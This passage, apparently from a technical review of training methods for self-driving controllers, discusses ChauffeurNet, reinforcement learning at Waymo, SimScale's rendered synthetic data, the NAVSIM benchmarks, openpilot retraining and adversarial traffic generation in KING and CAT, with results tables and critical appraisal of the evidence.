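The other technique, imitation dropout, addressed the conflict between copying a path and avoiding the collision on it. Bansal and colleagues divided the losses into two groups:

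L = w_imit ΣL_imit + w_env ΣL_env

The imitation losses compare the network's path, heading and speed with the target. The environment losses are the collision, on-road and geometry penalties and the errors on the two auxiliary tasks. For each training example, the program randomly set w_imit to 0 or 1 with equal probability and kept w_env at 1, so the imitation losses did not count in half of the examples. The geometry loss still kept the network near the target path, presumably even when that path ran through an obstacle, so imitation dropout reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

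### Results for each ingredient

ChauffeurNet compares five trained versions of the network, M0 to M4, in closed-loop simulation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-following well, with 20 scenarios for each. They differed in three harder sets of 20 scenarios each. In the first, the network had to steer around a car parked on the right side of a two-way street, at four locations and from five starting speeds. In the second, the car it was driving approached a bend away from the lane centre and pointing in the wrong direction. In the third, it came up behind a slower car on a straight road.

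These are the closed-loop results in *ChauffeurNet*:

| Version | Training | Passed parked car | Hit parked car | Recovered on the bend | Slowed for slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation with past-motion dropout | 20% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed paths | 55% | 45% | 50% | 95% |
| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | 40% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| M3 | M2 with imitation losses at half weight | 55% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
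| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 90% | 10% | 100% | 85% |

The recovery results are the clearest. M0 never returned to its lane, despite training on 60 days of driving data. With perturbed paths added, it recovered in half of the scenarios, those with lower starting speeds. It recovered in all of them only with both the perturbed paths and a lower weight on imitation. This is good evidence that perturbation helps a network recover, though the test closely resembles the training because both use a car with a random offset and heading error.

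Adding the environment losses at full imitation weight made no difference to recovery. M2 passed the parked car in three fewer scenarios than M1, a difference small enough to be chance. The environment losses seem to have helped only once imitation had less influence, which fits the idea that the two conflicted on the perturbed paths.

M4 hit the parked car in two of the 20 scenarios, by far the best result. Bansal and colleagues caution that this 10% collision rate isn't an absolute measure of performance, because in the fastest approaches the car may not have had time to steer around the obstacle. M4 failed in three of the 20 scenarios with the slow car, while M3 handled them all. The researchers attribute two of M4's failures to overly aggressive attempts to pass, in which the car grazed the left edge of the road.

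M4 did much better than M3 with the parked car, which is hard to explain because the two versions minimise the same loss on average. M4 switches the imitation losses off half of the time, so their average weight is 0.5, the same as their fixed weight in M3. Random switching makes training noisier and may lead the network to a different solution, but two training runs of the same version can also end up driving differently. The paper gives a single result for each version, so it is uncertain whether imitation dropout works better than a lower weight.

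The auxiliary tasks' own contribution is unknown, because the researchers added them in M2 together with all three penalties and no version had one without the other. The researchers also didn't test the penalties without perturbed paths, so their argument that the penalties need synthetic failures rests on how the losses work, not on a direct comparison.

The ChauffeurNet paper also tested whether M4 was reacting to the right things. The tests removed the stop sign from the map in 20 scenarios and the other vehicles in another 20. In every scenario, the car stopped when the sign or vehicle was there and drove on when it wasn't. This suggests that M4 wasn't relying on shortcuts, at least for two common causes of stopping.

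### Lower error, worse driving

Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, measuring the average distance between the predicted waypoints and the human driver's. M0 had a smaller error than M4, so a developer relying on this test would have chosen M0, which never recovered on the bend and hit the parked car in half of its attempts.

Such a reversal is possible because ordinary recordings contain so few situations in which M4's extra training would help. M0 was trained only to match the expert, while part of M4's training used perturbed paths and penalties that sometimes pulled it away from the expert's path. As a result, M4 is slightly less accurate on ordinary roads.

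The result changed when the researchers put perturbed examples into the open-loop test. M0 then had larger errors than M1 because it failed to steer the car back to the original path. Open-loop tests can therefore detect poor recovery if the test data contains recovery states.

### On a real car, and where it failed

After the simulations, Waymo replaced the planner in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan with ChauffeurNet and tested it on a private track. The minivan followed a curved lane, stopped at stop signs and made turns. Waymo published videos of these drives but no failure rates, and few unexpected events happen on a closed track. The company's regular planner combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, and Waymo called the bar for replacing it with a fully learned system "incredibly high".

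Bansal and colleagues list several remaining failures. The map extends only 64 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side, which is too short for some merges at T-junctions and some turns from fast roads. ChauffeurNet could not handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs without more training data. It occasionally got stuck while edging past obstacles at low speed, and some of the turns it planned were too wide to be possible. It was sometimes too aggressive in new and rare situations, such as when it tried to pass the slow car.

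The perturbations cannot address most of these failures. Moving the car half a metre within a recorded scene cannot add a U-turn if no driver made one, or make the traffic at a junction respond to the car.

Developers can find more unusual manoeuvres in recordings by also looking at other drivers. Sonmez and colleagues treat nearby vehicles as additional experts. They redraw the scene from another vehicle's position and train the planner to reproduce its path, choosing turning vehicles much more often than those driving straight. While Waymo's car waits at a red light, a vehicle beside it may be making a useful turn. They report that training this way with only 10% of the original dataset gives performance comparable to training on all of it, with fewer collisions. The planner learns from real decisions instead of fitted curves, but only in situations that some driver near the car has been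 in.

For highly interactive or rare situations, Bansal and colleagues expected that a network would have to explore in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

### The case for reinforcement learning

Researchers from Waymo, Google and UC Berkeley later tested this idea. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their controller also works from a processed description of the scene, including vehicle positions, road layout and traffic lights. It learns by maximising

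E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] + λE[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the expected reward when the controller drives in simulation. R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The second term is ordinary imitation, which grows with the probability the controller π gives the expert's actions in the recordings. The weight λ balances the two terms. In states far from the recordings, imitation provides little guidance, so the reward mostly determines what the controller learns.

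The reward is simple because the controller learns normal driving by imitation. It is zero while the car stays at least one metre from other vehicles and at least one metre inside the edge of the road. Within a metre of another vehicle, the penalty grows linearly as the gap closes and reaches 1 on contact. The penalty is also 1 at the road's edge and rises to a maximum of 2 one metre outside. The controller is therefore penalised before it collides or leaves the road, which worked better in tests than penalising only actual failures.

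BC-SAC combines behaviour cloning with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the controller learns to prefer actions with high estimates. ChauffeurNet's penalties apply to a path predicted from a state that the developers supplied, whereas BC-SAC's controller reaches new states through its own mistakes and has to deal with the consequences, much as in DAgger but with a reward instead of an expert.

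Lu and colleagues needed a way to find hard situations among millions of mostly uneventful segments. They trained a classifier on human-labelled examples to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the same segment in simulation. They used its scores to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate collection. Every method they tested did best overall when it trained on the hardest 10%, with these results:

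| Method | What it learns from | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Progress along route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | Recordings and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

A failure is a ten-second segment with at least one collision or road departure. Progress is the distance covered on the full test set relative to the human driver. The failure rates in the two columns are not directly comparable, because the hard segments and the full test set come from different collections.

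On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, and 55% fewer than behaviour cloning. Adding a reward therefore helped in dangerous situations. But on the full test set, MGAIL had slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC, and its lead grew when both trained on all the data (2.48% against 3.35%). BC-SAC also covered about a tenth less distance than behaviour cloning, so some of its safety may come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major increase in failures.

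Lu and colleagues also found that focusing too much on hard examples can increase failures. When behaviour cloning trained on only the hardest 1%, its failure rate on the hardest test segments rose from 5.79% to 7.66%. BC-SAC's rate also rose, to 3.61%, but this was still lower than either imitation method achieved with any training set. Imitation needs a large amount of ordinary driving to learn what a good driver cares about, while a reward specifies part of this directly. ChauffeurNet's low weight on perturbed examples makes sense for a similar reason.

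The simulated traffic makes the comparison less certain. Other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the controlled car did, so if it braked earlier than the human had, a vehicle that would have slowed down in reality could hit it from behind. The researchers examined 40 failures of each method and found that 15 of BC-SAC's were collisions of this kind, compared with six of MGAIL's. BC-SAC left the road twice and MGAIL eight times, but BC-SAC had seven collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while MGAIL had none.

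Lu and colleagues' results are strong evidence against relying on imitation alone, an approach Bansal and colleagues had already rejected. But Lu and colleagues did not compare BC-SAC with a controller trained like ChauffeurNet, on perturbed paths with penalties for collisions and road departures. Their results therefore do not show how much of the improvement on hard scenarios a developer could get from synthetic failures without reinforcement learning.

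## Rendering the car where it never drove: SimScale

ChauffeurNet's training data could show the car in a new position by redrawing a map, but a controller that works from camera images needs a new image for each displaced position. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) rendered such images from three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded streets. This added up to 237,000 synthetic driving situations to about 100,000 real ones without any new recordings. They trained controllers of three designs with and without the synthetic data, so the results do not depend on a single network.

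### Rebuilding a recorded street

3D Gaussian splatting describes a scene as a large collection of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, or Gaussians. Each has a position, a size, an orientation, a colour and an opacity. A fitting program renders the scene from where the real cameras were, compares the result with their images, and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. To colour a pixel, the renderer works through the Gaussians along the line of sight, from front to back:

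C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th Gaussian and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest Gaussian has an opacity of 0.7 and the next one 0.5, the first supplies 70% of the pixel's colour, the second 15%, and whatever lies behind them the remaining 15%.

After fitting, the renderer can place a virtual camera elsewhere in the scene. A lamp post has its own position in three dimensions, so it stays upright when the camera moves, whereas PilotNet distorted it by assuming flat ground. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, notes that the technique renders detailed images in real time. But the fitting program has no images to match for surfaces that no real camera recorded, so image quality drops as the virtual camera moves farther from the recorded path.

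Tian and colleagues used recordings with camera images, laser measurements and a labelled box around every vehicle. They used coloured laser points to set the Gaussians' starting positions. They modelled the background and each vehicle separately so they could move a vehicle without moving the street. They discarded reconstructions whose new views scored below 27 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy. At 27 decibels, the typical error is about 4.5% of the full brightness range.

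### From a recorded drive to a synthetic example

Each synthetic example covers two consecutive four-second periods. In the first, the car leaves the human driver's recorded path. In the second, a pseudo-expert drives on from the car's new position. The controller receives the rendered images up to the end of the first period and must predict the pseudo-expert's path.

For the first period, a program picks from 16,384 typical human trajectories. Each one it picks must end within 2 metres to the side of the car's recorded position, within 20 metres ahead of or behind it, and within 20 degrees of the recorded heading. The program spaces the end points evenly, half a metre apart across the road and 5 metres apart along it. It rejects any path on which the car would hit something, leave the road or otherwise drive badly.

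Other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the displaced car moves in front of another vehicle, the vehicle behind brakes, unlike the traffic in PilotNet's shifted recordings.

The program checks the pseudo-expert's path more strictly than the first path, because the network will learn to copy it. The path must obey every traffic rule, be comfortable for passengers and make reasonable progress. If it passes, the renderer produces the images. Training then samples at random from the combined real and synthetic examples. The real examples keep the controller close to human driving and limit the influence of rendering faults.

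### Two pseudo-experts

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of supplying the correct path. One, the recovery-based pseudo-expert, searches 103,288 recorded human trajectories for one that starts at about the displaced car's velocity and ends close to where the human driver was four seconds later. The chosen trajectory resembles the second half of ChauffeurNet's fitted curves, but a person drove it, usually on another street.

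The planner-based pseudo-expert is PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the exact positions of all vehicles from the simulator. It plans a new route from the displaced position and does not have to return to the recorded path. A car that has drifted towards the next lane might therefore continue into that lane if that is the better route. The planner's driving looks less human than the recovery-based driving, but it found a valid path more often. Five rounds of sampling yielded 237,000 planner-based examples and 147,000 recovery-based ones.

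A pseudo-expert is optional for controllers that score trajectories, such as GTRS-Dense, which predicts a score for each trajectory in a fixed list and uses those scores to choose one. Simulation can provide the true scores for training, so no single trajectory has to be marked as correct.

### How NAVSIM v2 scores a drive

Tian and colleagues tested the controllers on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, built from recorded drives. Its driving score, EPDMS (Extended Predictive Driver Model Score), multiplies four penalties by a weighted average of five other measures:

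EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

The penalties are for at-fault collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving in the wrong direction (DDC) and disobeying traffic lights (TLC). The average covers progress along the route (EP), keeping clear of imminent collisions (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). Each measure ranges from 0 for failure to 1, and most take only those two values. A car that incurs no penalty but makes 80% of the possible progress and fails at lane keeping scores 13/16, or 0.81. If it also leaves the drivable area, it scores 0. NAVSIM v2 ignores a violation if the human driver also committed it in the same scene, for example by crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle. Published scores are usually multiplied by 100.

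The navtest split contains 12,146 real situations. The controller receives real camera images and plans four seconds of driving, and the benchmark scores the plan. Navhard concentrates on difficult situations and adds a second stage. Before any controller takes the test, Cao and colleagues render views from positions around the point where the human driver was after four seconds. The controller plans again from each of these views. The benchmark gives the most weight to views close to where the controller's own first plan ended:

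w = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1

With the distance d in metres, a view at the end point has a weight of 1, a view 0.5 m away has 0.29, and a view 1 m away has less than 0.01. After normalisation, the nearest one or two views largely decide the second-stage score. The benchmark multiplies the scores of the two stages, which is why navhard totals are so low. A controller with 60 in one stage and 40 in the other gets about 24.

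This procedure approximates a closed-loop test without generating images while the controller drives. Across 83 planners, a reduced version of the score had a correlation of 0.89 with results from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. But those planners received exact object positions, so the comparison does not measure how controllers respond to rendered images.

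### What the synthetic data added

The three designs differ in how they arrive at a path. LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser, outputs a single path. DiffusionDrive starts from noisy candidate paths and refines them step by step. GTRS-Dense scores its fixed list, and Tian and colleagues tried it with two image networks, ResNet34 and the larger V2-99. This table gives the best version of each, with planner-based examples for LTF and DiffusionDrive and computed scores for GTRS-Dense:

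| Controller | navhard, total | navhard, first stage (real images) | navhard, second stage (rendered images) | navtest (real images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 → 30.2 | 61.3 → 66.3 | 39.2 → 44.8 | 81.5 → 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 → 32.6 | 66.7 → 67.5 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 84.2 → 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, ResNet34 | 38.3 → 46.9 | 67.1 → 72.4 | 55.8 → 63.4 | 82.3 → 84.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, V2-99 | 41.9 → 48.0 | 70.4 → 72.5 | 58.5 → 65.4 | 84.0 → 84.8 |

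Every controller improved on every test. On navtest, LTF closed about a third of the gap to the human driver's score of 90.3.

The total scores don't show that LTF and DiffusionDrive left the drivable area more often after training on displaced positions. In the second stage, the share of LTF's plans that stayed inside it fell from 69.0% to 66.9%, and DiffusionDrive's fell from 72.8% to 72.1%. LTF's total score rose mainly because of fewer collisions and better lane keeping. Only GTRS-Dense stayed on the road more often after the training, and its smaller version improved from 88.6% to 92.7%. Tian and colleagues also acknowledge a loss of comfort, which they attribute to the rule-based pseudo-expert.

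Planner-based examples gave higher navhard totals than recovery-based ones in all four cases, by 0.4 points for LTF and between 1.3 and 3.1 for the others. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the planner-based examples. The recovery-based pseudo-expert always steers towards the same recorded end point, so further examples from the same scene add little. Controllers do seem to learn different things from the two kinds of example. Averaging the predictions of three V2-99 controllers, one trained with each pseudo-expert and one on computed scores, raised the total to 50.9.

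### Familiarity with the renderer

Navhard's second stage also uses Gaussian splatting, and its images and SimScale's training data come from versions of the same reconstruction method, MTGS. A controller trained on SimScale's images has therefore been trained on the renderer's typical blur and ghosting, while the controller it is compared with was trained only on real photographs. The gains are larger on rendered images (5.6 to 7.6 points) than in the first stage (0.8 to 5.3), which is consistent with this exposure helping.

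A test by Cao and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar image quality has only a small effect. They took an LTF trained only on real images and tested it on the first-stage situations, once with the real photographs and once with rendered copies from the same positions. Its score dropped from 62.3 to 61.0. On rendered views from displaced positions, it fell to 44.2. Image quality thus lowered the score by about one point and displacement by about 17, so a controller could gain little merely by getting used to the renderer.

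However, that LTF never had the chance to use rendering faults as a shortcut, unlike PilotNet and comma.ai's early models. Faults in Gaussian splatting may also grow with displacement. If so, a SimScale controller could have learned the same shortcut, which would also work in navhard's second stage. With recovery-based examples, LTF did slightly worse on real first-stage images (60.7, down from 61.3) but gained 7.1 points on rendered ones. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but so could training on recovery states if it helps only displaced cars. A test like NVIDIA's, with two real drives at opposite edges of the lane, could separate the two explanations, but Tian and colleagues did not report one.

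The training data resembles the test in other ways. Both displace the car by up to 2 metres in half-metre steps, turn it by up to 20 degrees, and use the Intelligent Driver Model for traffic. SimScale also uses EPDMS to filter its examples and to compute the scores that train GTRS-Dense. The gains on real images, up to about five points on hard situations and up to three on ordinary ones, are therefore the safer estimate of what the method adds. Even the navtest figures should be read with some caution, because Cao and colleagues discourage reporting EPDMS on that split, where small differences in software can change the result.

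### More synthetic data from the same drives

To find out how far the method could go, Tian and colleagues kept the real data fixed, added synthetic examples in up to five rounds, and fitted the navhard score S to the total number of examples N:

S(N) = a(log N)² + b log N + c

If a is close to zero, each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. If a is negative, the curve flattens and eventually turns down. With planner-based examples, DiffusionDrive's score rose in a nearly straight line, but LTF's levelled off and began to fall once there was as much synthetic data as real data.

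The two networks are similar in size, so Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the output. Extra rounds give the network several good paths for nearly the same scene. If one example passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a network that must output a single path reduces its average error by aiming between them, at the obstacle. DiffusionDrive can represent both options and pick one. This explanation is plausible, but each curve fits three free parameters to only about six data points.

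Reactive traffic helped slightly more than replayed traffic, even though the reactive data contained 21,000 fewer examples. After two rounds, GTRS-Dense with ResNet34 scored 44.4 with reactive traffic and 43.7 with replayed traffic, and the V2-99 version scored 46.7 and 45.6. Replayed traffic alone still gave the ResNet34 version 5.4 of its 6.1-point improvement over real data.

The relative gain from synthetic examples stayed roughly constant, at around 22% for the smaller GTRS-Dense, when Tian and colleagues varied the real data from 10,000 to 100,000 situations and generated synthetic examples in proportion. A company with far more data might see a different result, since 100,000 four-second plans is not much driving.

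### What SimScale leaves out

All of SimScale's synthetic examples are fairly mild recovery states. Unlike ChauffeurNet, SimScale removes collisions and road departures, first when it displaces the car and again when it checks the pseudo-expert. It also discards an example if PDM-Closed cannot recover well, so the most difficult situations are the least likely to reach the network. The filter is reasonable, but the resulting data covers only near-collisions and near-departures and doesn't show the network what to do after an actual collision or departure.

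SimScale also moves vehicles around but, like PilotNet's image shifts, adds no new objects or weather.

Tian and colleagues list further limits in their supplement. Their displacements follow fixed rules and do not adapt to a particular controller's mistakes, so the researchers suggest letting a trained controller explore the simulator and collect its own recovery data. PDM-Closed fails in extreme cases, and the Intelligent Driver Model restricts the variety of traffic. The researchers also warn that unrealistic images could create risks in real corner cases.

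### Boxes and lines instead of photographs

Reconstruction takes a lot of computing. Cao and colleagues needed one to two hours per scene to prepare navhard. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAP* that training does not need realistic images, because driving depends more on geometry and movement than on textures and lighting.

RAP draws each scene from its labels. Vehicles, pedestrians and traffic cones become coloured boxes, lanes become lines, and traffic lights become upright blocks in the right colour. Everything fades with distance into a black background. The method needs no camera images, so it can use all of the source dataset's roughly 1,200 hours of labelled driving, of which only about 120 have camera recordings. RAP can also draw the view from any other vehicle in the scene, which Feng and colleagues used to add 200,000 examples of other drivers' manoeuvres.

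A network trained on coloured boxes still has to drive with real photographs. For real images that have a drawn copy, training therefore pulls the internal features of the photograph towards those of the drawing:

L_spatial = (1/N) Σⱼ ‖Fʳⱼ − Fˢⱼ‖²

Fʳⱼ and Fˢⱼ are the features of the real and the drawn image at location j, and N is the number of locations. A second loss trains a small classifier to tell real from drawn images by their average features, while the main network learns to make those features indistinguishable. This loss doesn't need matched pairs, so it can use all the drawn images.

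To test recovery training, Feng and colleagues added 8,500 displaced examples to 85,000 ordinary ones. The score stayed at 92.5 on the first version of NAVSIM, which has only one stage, but rose from 32.5 to 36.9 on navhard. None of the training images came from Gaussian splatting, so familiarity with the renderer cannot explain the 4.4-point gain. This makes it more likely that much of SimScale's second-stage gain is also real.

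SimScale's results partly support the case against realism. Tian and colleagues retrained GTRS-Dense on about 20,000 examples from reconstructions they had rejected as too inaccurate. The smaller version's score still rose from 38.3 to between 41.1 and 41.6, depending on the training method. The same number of examples from better reconstructions raised its score to between 41.2 and 42.9. Better reconstructions helped, but the displaced positions seem to have mattered more.

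Drawings lose whatever the labels omit. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a "Keep Left" sign has no label, and their controller follows the sign when given the photograph but takes the wrong path when given the drawing. They therefore treat drawings as a supplement to real images. RAP's advantage in closed-loop driving was also small. Its compact version succeeded on 37.3% of the 220 CARLA routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark, compared with 35.9% for iPad, the planner whose design it adapts, a difference of three routes.

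### Retraining openpilot on its own mistakes

SimScale chooses displaced positions before training begins, whereas the method in *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the controller find them. The researchers adapted comma.ai's openpilot for a challenge run on AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, which renders reconstructed real scenes from wherever the controller steers the car. They report that their entry came third.

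They froze openpilot's image network, added inputs for the route and the car's motion, and trained about 5% of the parameters. They first trained the controller on human recordings, including 70,000 views displaced by up to a metre. In five rounds of closed-loop training, the controller then drove in the simulator, and the states it reached became training data, as in DAgger. A program with access to the map usually supplied the path back. It calculated a smooth return to the route in 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, using the shortest time that kept sideways acceleration within 4 metres per second squared. It could handle cars up to 5 metres and 60 degrees out of position.

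For 41,000 other states there was no target path, only a penalty:

L_body = max(0, 0.3 − d)

Here d is the distance in metres between the planned outline of the car and the nearest road edge or vehicle in its path. The penalty resembles ChauffeurNet's losses for collisions and road departures, but the network can reduce it only by shifting the path sideways, not by slowing down.

AlpaSim gives a drive zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, up to a maximum of 1. On 433 scenes that were not used for training, the results were:

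| Version | Mean score | Scenes scored zero | Left road or route | At-fault front collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After training on recordings | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After closed-loop training | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |

The shipped version of openpilot cannot follow a route through junctions, so its low score is not a fair measure of the product. In the last two rows, which are more informative, driving in the simulator cut road and route departures by more than two thirds but left front collisions unchanged.

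Gao and colleagues tested the system by removing one component at a time. Removing the examples of returning to the route lowered the score by 0.117. Removing the displaced recordings lowered it by 0.063, even though the controller still trained on its own mistakes. They suggest that invented displacements surround every recorded moment, while a controller's own drives cover only the errors it happens to make. Removing the clearance penalty made no measurable difference in the full system, but in an earlier version with no return paths to copy, examples trained with the penalty alone added 0.111 to the score.

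Removing a hand-written rule that limits the car's speed according to openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead caused the largest loss, 0.150, and raised the number of scenes with front collisions from 15 to 76. The ablations are more careful than most, with confidence intervals and several training runs for many comparisons, but the researchers also used these 433 scenes to choose their method, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat too high.

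### High NAVSIM scores and poor closed-loop driving

Gao and colleagues ran the same controllers on navtest and on three closed-loop simulators that render reconstructed streets. All the scores are better when higher:

| Controller | navtest EPDMS | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
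| Lao Siji | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot as shipped | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

The top five controllers on navtest score within about three points of each other, but on AlpaSim the best of them scores nearly five times as high as the worst, and the two leaders have the lowest navtest scores of the five. Those two, Lao Siji and py123d_garage, a TransFuser that the challenge organisers retrained, were both trained in AlpaSim, which partly explains their lead there. HUGSIM is a fairer comparison because none of the six controllers was trained on it, and there WA-JEPA, the navtest leader, is level with both. Gao and colleagues draw no statistical conclusion from so few controllers.

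The table weakens SimScale's navtest results as evidence of better driving, because a gain of one to three points is about the size of the differences that did not predict closed-loop performance here. It casts less doubt on the navhard results, since Gao and colleagues did not include that benchmark. Tian and colleagues did not test on AlpaSim or any other simulator in which the controller keeps driving from its own position.

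Lao Siji's remaining collisions mostly involve timing. Over three training runs, the final controller caused 44 front collisions. Ten happened in left turns, nine of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human driver's timing was known, the controller was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. The program that supplied the return paths never called for slowing down, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether closed-loop training could teach the controller to brake.

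## Generating rare traffic and rare objects: KING, OpenLongTail and M4World

Training on displaced positions left Lao Siji's front collisions unchanged. These crashes depend on other road users as much as on the controlled car, and ordinary recordings contain few of the moments that lead to them. A developer can instead leave the controlled car where it is and make the traffic around it more dangerous. Researchers call traffic adversarial when a program has altered it to make a controller fail.

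*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) starts from an uneventful drive in the CARLA simulator. It gradually changes the steering and acceleration of nearby vehicles until the controller crashes. The crash becomes a training example if a good driver could have avoided it.

### Steering other cars into the controller's path

Each scene lasts 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps, and contains one, two or four vehicles that KING can alter. Each vehicle has a steering and an acceleration value at every step, so a scene with four vehicles has 640 numbers to choose. Trying random values is slow, so KING calculates whether to raise or lower each number.

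This requires a formula that links a vehicle's steering to its later position. KING uses the bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. In its simplest form, the heading changes at each step according to

ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + (v/ℓ) tan(δ) Δt

Here ψ is the heading, v the speed, ℓ the distance between the axles, δ the steering angle and Δt the length of a step. The car then moves vΔt along its heading. At 10 metres per second, with axles 2.5 metres apart and steps of a quarter of a second, one degree of steering for a single step turns the car by one degree. Four seconds later, the car is about 70 centimetres to the side of where it would otherwise have been. Because the formula is smooth, the program can calculate how a small change in any of the 640 numbers affects the gap to the controlled car at every later step.

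The program adjusts the numbers to reduce a total cost:

C = D + λR + γO

D is the average distance between the controlled car and whichever altered vehicle stays closest to it, so reducing D moves that vehicle closer. Using only the closest vehicle discourages scenes where several cars converge on the controlled car at once. R rises when two altered vehicles come too close to each other, and O rises when one of them nears the edge of the road. The weights λ and γ set how much R and O count.

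After each adjustment, the program runs the scene again and the controller reacts to the new traffic. An exact gradient would include that reaction, since moving another car changes what the controller sees and therefore how it steers. KING leaves the reaction out of the gradient and accounts for it only by rerunning the scene. This saves computing time and lets the method work with CARLA's cameras, which provide no gradient. With three minutes per route, KING found a collision in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 75.8% when it used the exact gradient and 68.3% for the best of five other search methods. A collision counted only if the altered vehicles had stayed on the road and not hit each other.

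### Retraining on avoidable crashes

A driver who is trying to cause a crash can hit almost any car, and a scene in which every action ends in a crash contains no useful driving for a controller to imitate. Hanselmann and colleagues therefore test each scene with a pseudo-expert, a rule-based program that knows the exact position of every vehicle. If the program gets through safely, they keep the scene and use the program's driving as the training label. The pseudo-expert found no safe way through about a fifth of the scenes. A better driver might have avoided a crash in some of these, so the filter probably removes a few useful examples.

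The researchers attacked the controllers TransFuser, which uses a camera and LiDAR, and AIM-BEV, which plans from an exact overhead map. Both crashed in at least 80% of the scenes with four altered vehicles. The avoidable crashes included cut-ins, head-on collisions, bad merges and side impacts at junctions.

Only AIM-BEV went on to the retraining experiment. KING produced about 300 avoidable crashes for it, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. They also tested it on 82 short routes through junctions in a CARLA town that KING had not used, with dense traffic and dangerous situations written by hand. These are Hanselmann and colleagues' results:

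| Data for further training | Collisions, held-out KING scenes | Collisions, hand-written junction scenes | Driving score, junction scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 86.7 |
| Ordinary traffic | 57.1% | 19.5% | 86.9 |
| KING scenes | 28.6% | 6.1% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 90.2 |

The fall from 100% to 28.6% exaggerates the benefit. The original controller crashes in every KING scene because the program designed the scenes to make it crash. The other vehicles follow fixed paths once the search is over, so a controller that reaches the junction slightly earlier or later may avoid the crash by luck. Extra training on ordinary traffic changed the controller's driving enough to cut the crash rate to 57.1%, without teaching it anything about dangerous traffic. It is fairer to compare 28.6% with that figure, which still means half as many crashes.

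The junction scenes are better evidence because they were not generated by KING and are set in different towns from its training data. After training on both ordinary driving and KING scenes, AIM-BEV crashed on about seven of the 82 routes, down from about 14, while the pseudo-expert crashed on three. Training on KING scenes alone gave slightly fewer crashes but a lower driving score, because the car completed less of its routes. Lu and colleagues' experiments at Waymo also showed that a controller needs ordinary driving alongside the hard cases.

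AIM-BEV receives the exact road layout and the exact position of every vehicle. It learned to respond better to vehicles whose positions it was given, so the experiment cannot show whether a controller with cameras would detect them in time.

### Attacks that follow the controller's progress

KING generated its training scenes once, against a controller that was already trained. After retraining, that controller may have new weaknesses that the old scenes do not cover. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead generates new attacks throughout training. Its controller is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress and a penalty for crashing, so no pseudo-expert has to supply the right response.

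CAT takes a nine-second recording of real traffic and keeps the first second. A network trained to predict traffic then proposes 32 ways in which one chosen vehicle might continue, each with a probability. CAT compares them with the controller's last five drives through the same scene and gives each proposal i a score:

scoreᵢ = Pᵢ × Σⱼ Qⱼcᵢⱼ

Pᵢ is the probability of the proposed movement, and Qⱼ is the weight of the controller's drive j. cᵢⱼ is 0 if the two paths never touch and 0.99ᵏ if they first collide at step k. Suppose the five drives each have a weight of 0.2 and any collisions happen early enough that c is about 1. A wild swerve with a probability of 1% that would hit the controller in all five drives scores 0.01. A cut-in with a probability of 10% that would hit it in only two scores 0.04, so CAT chooses the cut-in. Weighting by probability keeps the attacks reasonably close to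 how people drive.

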